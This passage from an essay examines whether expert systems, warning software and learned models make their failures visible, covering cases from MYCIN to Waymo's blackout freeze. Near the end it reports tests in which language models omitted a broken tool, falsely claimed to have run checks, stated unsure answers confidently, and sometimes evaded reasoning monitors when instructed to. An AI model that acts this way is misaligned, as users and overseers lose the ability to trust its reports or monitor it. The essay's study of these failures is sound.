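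Other versions are more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from about the same time, Lenat replaced the skin program with MYCIN and the car with a broken bicycle. He said that anyone who asks MYCIN to help treat the bicycle will learn what kind of meningitis it probably has. In WIRED's interview *CYC-O*, he told the story about MYCIN and a rusted-out car. A version he wrote with R. V. Guha is a complete dialogue about a 1969 Chevrolet, in which the program asks whether there are spots on the body, what color they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere, and then diagnoses measles. The pun on "trunk" suggests that somebody composed the exchange as a joke.

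None of these versions gives a date for the run or names the person at the keyboard. The story is best read as a thought experiment that became more specific as people retold it, much like the story of the network and the tanks.

A real run would also be less likely to go the way the story does, because MYCIN prompted its user for laboratory results, and someone with a bicycle would have had to answer "unknown" to most questions. MYCIN ignored any rule whose conditions it could not establish, so it would have had little basis for a diagnosis. To get one, the user would have to describe rust as spots on the body. MYCIN's builders had left it to physicians to judge when the program was appropriate. Its rules interpreted cultures from blood and spinal fluid, so a physician had to suspect an infection and order the culture before consulting it.

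Still, Lenat was right that nothing in such a program's rules distinguishes a car from a person. If the user answers the program's questions about a car, the diagnosis of measles looks exactly like one for a child. The standard example of brittleness is therefore a failure that is both abrupt and silent.

### Cholera, a lie and a loan

McCarthy gave a more realistic example in his 1984 article *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He wrote that if a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN had no facts about death or about how an illness develops from day to day. McCarthy assumed that the physician would know to treat the diarrhea as well.

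This too is an illustration, not the record of a consultation. But MYCIN was built for blood and spinal infections, and an intestinal infection is just outside that range, so it is the kind of case in which brittleness matters most. A physician would immediately reject a diagnosis of measles in a car, but tetracycline is a sensible drug for cholera, and the only sign of trouble is the missing advice about fluids.

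Lenat's talk describes another silent failure. Under a typical diagnostic rule, if the doctor asks whether a patient has some problem and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has it. This works until the question concerns something people lie about, such as insanity in the family. Eventually the program gives a wrong diagnosis, somebody traces it to the rule, and the developers add an exception for subjects patients might lie about. Lenat presented this as the normal way to improve an expert system. It depends on a person noticing, possibly much later, that a diagnosis was wrong.

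Lenat and Guha also described a program that approves a car loan for an applicant who is 18 years old and has worked at the same job for 20 years. A range check would not catch the error, because each number is ordinary on its own. Somebody would have had to write a rule that compares them.

Researchers who built expert systems knew that these systems could fail silently. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues quoted McCarthy's remark that such programs usually do not recognize their own limitations. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik similarly wrote in *Expert Systems* that programs like MYCIN hold their knowledge explicitly but often do not specify where that knowledge stops applying.

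### What the evaluations tested

Two well-known evaluations measured how well such programs performed. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues gave MYCIN ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for the same patients. Eight outside experts then judged all the prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing which came from MYCIN.

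The experts judged each prescriber 80 times. They found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of those judgments (65%), compared with 34 to 50 for the five specialists and 24 for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable infection.

This is strong evidence that MYCIN worked well on meningitis, but every patient had meningitis, so the study could not show whether the program would have failed abruptly, or visibly, on illnesses outside its field. Within its field, the experts rejected 28 of its 80 prescriptions, and the rejected ones looked no different from the rest. They may not all have been mistakes, since the same experts rejected the specialists' advice even more often.

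Eta Berner and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases that ten experts had prepared from real patients. These programs covered much more of medicine than MYCIN. As with MYCIN, people had written the programs' knowledge, but much of it was weighted links between findings and diseases instead of if-then rules.

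Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the listed diagnoses were relevant. But each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of.

Berner and colleagues came closer to testing unforeseen cases, because some of the correct diagnoses were missing from at least one program's knowledge base. A program can't name a disease that nobody has entered, but it can still rank the others, and the resulting list has the same form as one that includes the right answer. But these were still ordinary medical patients, whose physicians had described them in each program's vocabulary. Neither evaluation included a healthy person, a patient with a broken leg or anything like the rusty car.

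### The program that configured VAX computers

Parnas doubted even the VAX configuration program, which was widely cited as a practical success. He had recently read a paper, which he did not name, reporting that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare" that was poorly understood, badly structured and hard to change. Configuring a VAX did not sound difficult to him, since the manufacturer built the computers from well-understood parts, and he believed good conventional software could replace the program.

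Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik described the program's history a year later. The Digital Equipment Corporation and a group at Carnegie Mellon University began it in 1978 as R1, which Digital later called XCON. It added or substituted parts in a customer's order until the order was complete and consistent, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. By 1986 it was configuring more than 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems, faster and more accurately than before.

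Their account supports Parnas on maintenance. The program had grown from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of work. It was still expensive to maintain, though Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik judged it well worth the money. Researchers were already rebuilding it with better tools. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and was becoming harder to change.

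The history gives less support to Parnas's other claims. Digital's three attempts to automate the task with conventional programming had failed, partly because nobody could follow how the pieces of those programs interacted. These failures suggest that the task was harder than it sounded to Parnas, though he could have replied that the attempts were badly engineered.

The program also did not grow only through the case-by-case patching he had complained about. About half of the new rules refined what the program already covered, about 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% gave it new tasks, such as laying out cables. A conventional program would have needed that work too.

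Digital could see XCON's mistakes, but XCON did not report them. It produced the same kind of diagrams for a configuration with a missing part as for a correct one. People discovered the error when they could not get the machine running and had to wait for the part. Someone at Digital then classified the reported problem as a wrong description of a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a typing error in the order, or a misunderstanding by the person who reported it. Only the missing rules are brittleness in the usual sense. Managers saw so many mistakes in the early versions that they almost canceled the project three times.

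This program's failures were silent at first and became visible later, because a computer with a missing part does not work. Someone using a diagnosis has no such test, because patients sometimes recover on the wrong drug or die on the right one.

### Four false alarms

The best-documented failures of the period were in warning and weapon software. People had written its logic by hand, though not from experts' rules of thumb. The critics of Strategic Computing cited some of these failures in the assessment that *Computers and People* reprinted.

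On October 5, 1960, only a few days after the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began operating, its radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway. The system reported a missile attack to the North American air defense command (NORAD) in Colorado. According to later accounts, it gave a certainty of 99.9%, though these accounts are less reliable than an official inquiry would be.

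A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the software matches the echo to a recent pulse, the moon appears to be a much nearer object. Officers at NORAD doubted the warning. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, and nothing else indicated an attack.

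On November 9, 1979, computer screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training exercise that someone had mistakenly fed into the live system. The exercise was meant to look like a real attack, so nobody could tell from the screens that it wasn't one. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. They called off the alert after about six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

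On June 3, 1980, the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. Officers there called NORAD, whose own sensors showed nothing. Investigators traced the fault to a chip, worth less than a dollar, in a device that sent messages to the command posts. To test the line, the device constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The failing chip changed some zeros to 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

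A simple check could have made this failure visible. If every message had ended with the sum of its digits, 200 would have arrived with a sum of 0, and the receiving computer could have rejected it. The designers had not provided an effective check, although such checks were already common in commercial systems. Still, of the four false alarms, this one looked most like a malfunction, because the faulty numbers were erratic and the screens at different command posts disagreed.

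The fourth alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. By Petrov's account, the system gave its warning the highest level of reliability. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would have used far more than five missiles, he did not yet trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds into the satellite's sensors had caused the alarm. No official report is public, so the details come from what he and his commander recalled years later.

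These alarms were impossible to overlook, but they were not visible failures, because the systems reported an attack and gave no message that the data were suspect. The officers recognized the errors because they had other sources of information, including radars, other command posts and the news.

### The missile at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

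When a Patriot's radar first detected an object, the software predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and searched only the range gate, a small region around that point. The system tracked the object if it was there and otherwise treated the first detection as false.

The prediction depended on the time since the computer had been switched on. The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 has in decimal, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. This produced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second. After 100 hours, the total was

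100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

The Army had designed the Patriot as a mobile system that would run for only a few hours at each site. After about 20 hours of running, the range gate had shifted far enough for a Scud to be outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

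The error grew gradually, in proportion to the running time, but its effect was abrupt because a missile is either inside the range gate or outside it. The crew also could not see the failure, because a battery that had rejected a real missile looked the same to them as one with nothing to shoot at.

The Israelis had noticed the drift two weeks earlier in data recorded from their own Patriots. The Army prepared a correction and warned its crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without specifying a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute, so even a crude on-screen message after eight hours of running might have saved the soldiers.

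### How many of the failures were visible

| Failure | What the system displayed | Sign of doubt | How people found the error | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Missile attack | None; reportedly near-certain | Officers at NORAD had no other evidence of an attack | Unforeseen input |
| Training data, 1979 | Massive attack | None | Officers checked satellites and radars directly | Operator error |
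| Chip, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | None, but screens disagreed | Officers telephoned NORAD | Hardware fault |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Five missiles | None; reportedly the highest reliability | Petrov doubted so small an attack | Unforeseen input |
| Dhahran, 1991 | No target to engage | None | Israelis saw the drift in recordings, but the correction came too late | Unforeseen running time, with a rounding error |

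Only three of the five cases bear directly on brittleness. In 1979 and 1980, the screens would have shown an attack even if the software had been ready for every situation in the sky, although better software could have rejected the corrupted messages. In the other cases, the designers had not allowed for the moon, the sunlit clouds or the long running time. Each of these conditions produced a sudden, serious error, as the critics of the 1980s would have predicted, and the system did not indicate that anything was wrong.

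So none of the five shows an abrupt, visible failure. The expert systems don't provide a clear case either. In the measles and cholera stories the programs failed silently, the two evaluations did not test programs outside their fields, and XCON's errors surfaced only after it had finished its work.

Some failures were visible. MYCIN rejected answers it did not recognize, the radar in DARPA's plan lost its tracks in front of its operators, and the space shuttle launch that Parnas mentioned failed to start. In these cases, either the input did not match an expected form or the system stopped doing something that people were watching it do.

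Five cases are too few to estimate how often hand-written software fails silently. If 45% of its failures were visible, five chosen at random would still all be silent about 5% of the time (0.55^5), so even a visible rate that high is hard to rule out. The five cases were also not chosen at random. In 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American warning system had produced more than 100 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough to need evaluation, and only a few became famous.

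Selection affects both visible and silent failures. A program that stops with an error message is seldom news, so many visible failures are probably missing from the list. A silent failure is recorded only if somebody eventually discovers it. If the Scud at Dhahran had landed in the desert, the missed engagement might have gone unnoticed.

These cases refute the claim that hand-written programs reliably showed when they had failed. They can't settle whether learned systems fail silently more often, because that would require counting silent and visible failures in both kinds of system. They do suggest one advantage of the older software. Investigators could usually identify the exact cause afterward, down to a chip or a rounding error, and calculate how large its effect had been. This came too late for the soldiers at Dhahran, but it helped later batteries.

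## Whether learned systems signal their errors

The crew at Dhahran had no target on their screen and no way to tell that the software had rejected a real one. A learned system usually gives its operators a probability with each answer. If the probability were low whenever the answer was likely to be wrong, people could check the doubtful answers, and the complaint about silent failure would be much weaker. Researchers have spent years testing whether these probabilities are reliable enough for this, and whether developers can get a system to decline to answer when it is unsure.

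### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration by grouping a system's answers by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. If about 900 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 700 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points.

Most systems state many levels of confidence, so researchers group the answers into bands by confidence and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If the same system also gives 3,000 answers at 60% confidence and gets 1,800 of them right, the gap in that band is zero, and the average over all 4,000 answers is only 5 points. The gap is still 20 points for the other 1,000 answers, which people are most likely to accept without checking.

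A small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't make the confidence useful. A system that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has no gap, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

### The price of declining

If a system's confidence varies with its chance of being right, it can abstain when its confidence is low. In the invented example below, a perfectly calibrated system has answered 1,000 questions.

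| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

If the system answers every question, it is wrong 23.5% of the time. If it hands over the 200 questions on which it is 40% confident, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) drops to 80% and its error rate to 14.4%. If it answers only when it is 95% confident, its error rate falls to 5% and its coverage to 50%. Someone else then has to handle 500 questions, 290 of which the system would have answered correctly.

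A confidence threshold is worthwhile only while the confidence is accurate. Suppose 100 unfamiliar cases arrive, and the system gets all of them wrong at 95% confidence, as the fever score did with the broken thermometer. Even the strictest threshold stops none of them. The system now answers 600 questions and gets 125 wrong, so its error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

### Confidence when the data shift

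Signalling their own errors was a serious weakness of neural networks in 2019. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the leading methods for estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data, including photographs with the kinds of artificial damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich had devised. As the damage became more severe, accuracy fell and calibration generally got worse. Methods that were well calibrated on data like the training data were often poorly calibrated on data that differed from it.

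One popular remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The chest X-ray in the earlier example, with scores of 2, 0 and −1, had a top probability of 0.84. Dividing its scores by 2 lowers that to 0.63. Engineers pick the constant that gives the best calibration on familiar images they have set aside. It then stays fixed, correcting for the network's overconfidence on those images. The knee X-ray, whose scores differed from one another by the same amounts, would also drop to 0.63, so the probabilities still would not distinguish it from the chest X-ray. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but fell behind other methods as the shift grew.

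Ensembles did best on most of the measures. An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data. Suppose three networks give a strange image "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10. The average, 0.45, reasonably reflects doubt, though one of the networks was nearly certain. On familiar images the networks mostly agree, so the average stays high.

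Comparing the predictions of an ensemble of networks detects only inputs on which the networks disagree. If all of them have learned to recognize a hospital by the metal token on its X-rays, their predictions will agree, and the ensemble will be confident on the same poor basis as each network.

### Translations that read well

Machine translation had a sharper contrast between visible and silent errors. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared neural translation systems with the statistical systems that neural networks were then replacing, training both on one kind of text and testing them on others. The neural systems lost more accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, and their mistakes also looked different.

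One test sentence, taken from film subtitles, was the German for "Look around you". A neural system trained on computer manuals translated it as "Switches to paused", and another neural system produced "Take heed of your own souls." Both are good English but unrelated to the original. A statistical system produced "Schaue by dich around", which leaves two German words untranslated, so any reader can see that the translation has failed. Koehn and Knowles worried most about people who use a translator to get the gist of a foreign text, since they can't compare the output with the original.

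Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, also found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but wrote awkwardly, while neural systems mostly wrote fluently but lost the meaning. They tried several remedies, which raised the neural systems' overall scores, but even then those systems preserved the meaning only slightly better than the statistical ones.

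Some learned systems also failed visibly. The statistical systems learned from examples, assembling translations from a table of phrases found in their training text, and copied a word unchanged if the table had no entry for it. MYCIN similarly rejected a typed answer that was not among those it expected. These failures were visible because each system had a limited list and a way of handling anything missing from it. A neural translator builds its output word by word from whatever is probable, so it always has a next word to produce.

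*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited the test with a large language model adapted to one kind of text at a time. It reports that the model translated better than the older networks on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, but still did markedly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The errors included wrong technical terms, the wrong style, and some invented content.

### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

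Unlike these translators, a chatbot can say that it doesn't know. Early language models often failed to answer a question, and might instead repeat it, change the subject or refuse. Developers then made the models larger and trained them with human feedback to be more helpful.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared successive models from several families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and sorted their responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The newer models avoided far fewer questions and got more right, but they also gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often than the early models. People checking the answers frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions.

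The study's other main result was that the models did better on questions that people find easy, but no level of difficulty was low enough for users to rely on the answers. Such a level would have given users something like the documented domain that Parnas asked for. They could have used the models only for simple sums and left the rest to a person.

The models in that comparison are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues found a tendency in how developers were improving their models, which raises the question of why developers would train models to guess.

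### Why guessing paid

Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed a two-stage answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They began by asking three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text like its training text. Kalai and colleagues argued that this would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. A model can learn spelling from enough examples because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. A model that has never seen the date, but has seen thousands of sentences of the form "she was born on", will fill in a plausible one. They estimated how often this should happen from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, which indicates how many others do not appear at all.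 If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further and measure it on tests, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than one that answers "I don't know". A model that gives that answer whenever it is uncertain will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

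Their remedy is to change the scoring. A test would state a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering gains points on average only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 and should decline. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

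The rule also penalizes overconfidence. The system that gave 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and got 700 right would have answered every question at t = 0.75, because its confidence was above the threshold. It would have scored 700 − 3 × 300 = −200 points, compared with 0 for not answering at all.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the best-known tests to adopt such a rule, because they doubted that adding a few tests for made-up answers would help much while the main rankings still rewarded guessing. Their argument about incentives is persuasive, but it assumes that the model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right. A scoring rule can stop a model from guessing when that estimate is low, but if a broken thermometer doesn't lower the estimate, the rule gives the model no reason to decline to answer.

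### What late 2026 models do when they don't know

*AA-Omniscience*, a test run by the independent AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong guesses. It began with 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and refusals don't change the score. In the formula above, the penalty is 1 point and t is 0.5, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is better than even.

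When the test first appeared, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model does not get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of answering partially or refusing. The lowest rate in its November 2025 announcement was 28%, for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

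Scores have since risen a great deal. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Artificial Analysis then dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On November 1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. The table shows how three models divided their answers, calculated from the published net scores and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 took the older version of the test in spring 2026. The last three columns give the score each model would have had with a penalty of 0, 1 or 3 points per wrong answer.

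| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 57 | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model on the test. But about one in four of its full answers is wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which declines or only partly answers more than a third of the questions. Fable 5.1 is the better model if wrong answers carry no penalty. At a penalty of 3, which Kalai and colleagues' rule gives for a confidence threshold of 75%, it scores almost nothing, while Carbon keeps most of its score. Opus 5.5 probably lies between them. It got at most about 66% of the questions right, so its net score of 48 (correct minus wrong) means that it got at most about 18%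 wrong.

The lowest hallucination rate in November was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In the September results, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards. A small model that knows little can achieve that rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong, so a low rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

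These results undercut the claim that learned systems can't decline to answer. The hallucination rate of the best large models has fallen from 28% to 4% in a year, even though the questions got harder. The wide spread between models released within months of each other also suggests that the rate depends heavily on what developers choose to reward. As of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis counted this test toward its overall model ranking, so at least one widely watched ranking had begun to penalize guessing, as Kalai and colleagues proposed.

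The test doesn't show whether the models are calibrated, because it doesn't measure their confidence. A perfectly calibrated model maximizing its score would answer every question on which it had more than a 50% chance of being right, and would give many wrong answers. Its user, who sees only the answers, could not tell which had a 55% chance of being right and which had a 99% chance.

### What the developers report

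Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic openly reports its models' tendency to guess in these cards. In the card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. This is a smaller instance of the pattern Zhou and colleagues had described two years earlier.

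Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is more troubling than an ordinary mistake, which is hard to flag because nothing inside the system marks it as doubtful. In these cases there was a sign of doubt that didn't reach the user.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement on several related tests. In conversations where users had complained of factual errors by earlier models, Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. These conversations are unusually difficult, so the results don't show how often Astra is wrong in normal use. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but these figures come from OpenAI's own testing and should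 not be compared with the independent rates above.

Another OpenAI test measures more directly whether a model's failures are visible to the user. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken, and the testers count how often its final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. On programming tasks chosen to tempt a model into false reports, such as claiming to have run a check it had not run, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its products.

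A ratio doesn't show how common the failure is. A tenfold improvement could be a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and the difference would matter to a hospital. A broken tool is also among the easiest problems to report, because the tool returns an error and the model only has to pass it on. A search that works but returns an outdated page produces no error.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

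Engineers who accept that a system's own confidence is unreliable often propose adding a separate check. They either train the system to give low confidence on strange inputs, using examples of such inputs, or attach a detector that flags any input that looks too different from the training data.

The evidence that this works is mixed. Slightly unfamiliar inputs are the main difficulty, as they were with the noise training that Hein and colleagues tried, and medical records pose the same problem. *Trust Issues* (2020) describes tests of many methods for estimating uncertainty on groups of hospital patients who differed from those in the training data. Almost none of the methods could reliably identify these patients. A patient from an unfamiliar group still has a pulse, blood pressure and age within the usual ranges, so the record may contain little to set off a detector.

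Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces mostly false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones. About one flag in 63 is correct, and the people checking the flags will soon stop taking them seriously.

With language models, developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second model might detect from that text that the first was guessing. This would have been useful with Opus 5, if its doubts appeared there. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, mainly to catch harmful actions rather than factual errors. But it reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating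 information. In tests that instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A model has no reason to hide an honest mistake, so the finding bears only indirectly on ordinary errors, but it means developers can't assume that written reasoning will keep getting more informative as models improve.

### An alarm for sepsis

The best-studied learned system in American hospitals is probably the sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells medical records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The model frequently calculates a risk score from each hospitalized patient's record and alerts the staff when the score is high. The original version was a logistic regression, like the pneumonia classifier described earlier, but with more inputs.

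In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, testing it independently of the developer on their own hospital's patients. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, the model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

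The system missed these patients silently, just as the hand-written rule overlooked the pneumonia patient without a fever. Staff at Michigan learned the failure rate only because researchers went back through the records to see who had developed sepsis.

Epic has since issued a second version, which hundreds of hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much higher than the first version's at Michigan. But performance varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, a step hospitals commonly skip before adopting such tools.

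The AUC may also overstate the model's performance. The model scores a hospital patient many times during a stay, but the usual evaluation keeps only the highest score before sepsis begins. If a patient gets 99 low scores and one high score in the days before sepsis, the evaluation counts the patient as identified. A nurse who looked at the chart at a random moment would almost certainly have seen a low score.

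*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of a sepsis model both by patient and by prediction on 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

| Measure | Highest score per patient | Every score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |

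About six in seven of the sepsis model's alerts were false when counted by patient, and 24 in 25 were false when counted by individual score. These figures come from a preprint that uses one definition of sepsis, and a different definition could change them. Still, an alarm that is wrong this often creates another kind of silent failure, because staff who have learned to dismiss alerts will also dismiss the correct ones. Parnas worried about programs that are right so often that people stop checking them, but people can also stop paying attention to a program that is usually wrong, such as the sepsis model.

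### The blackout in San Francisco

Driverless cars can signal that they are unsure by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's driverless taxis froze mid-ride across the city. Some halted at the dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. According to Fortune (2025), others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, after tow trucks had spent hours removing cars.

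Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car could also send the company's staff a request to confirm that it had made the safest choice, and the cars sent so many requests that the staff could not keep up. Smart Cities Dive quotes this explanation from a statement Waymo issued three days later.

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes a person one minute. Four people can handle the resulting 200 requests an hour. If a blackout then makes each car meet a dark traffic light every five minutes and ask for help each time, there are 12,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 200 people. Parnas had observed that fail-soft designs succeed only if failures are rare and independent of one another. Requests for help have to meet the same condition, and a blackout violates it by confusing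 every car at once. The real blackout also disrupted cellular networks, which can cut the cars off from the people they rely on.

A stopped car with its hazard lights on clearly signals that it has failed. That is better than the Autopilot crashes Cummings described, in which the cars kept driving and hit things they had not detected. But a stopped car can still do harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block ambulances and fire engines. In SDI the harm would have been greater, because a defense that held fire until a person confirmed the target would have let the warheads through.

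Waymo responded by having its cars abstain less. It announced a fleet-wide software update to let them cross dark intersections "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. The update raises coverage and reduces requests for confirmation, at the risk of more errors, as in the example with 1,000 questions. Whether it is an improvement depends on how often the cars are wrong at the dark intersections they now cross without a person checking.
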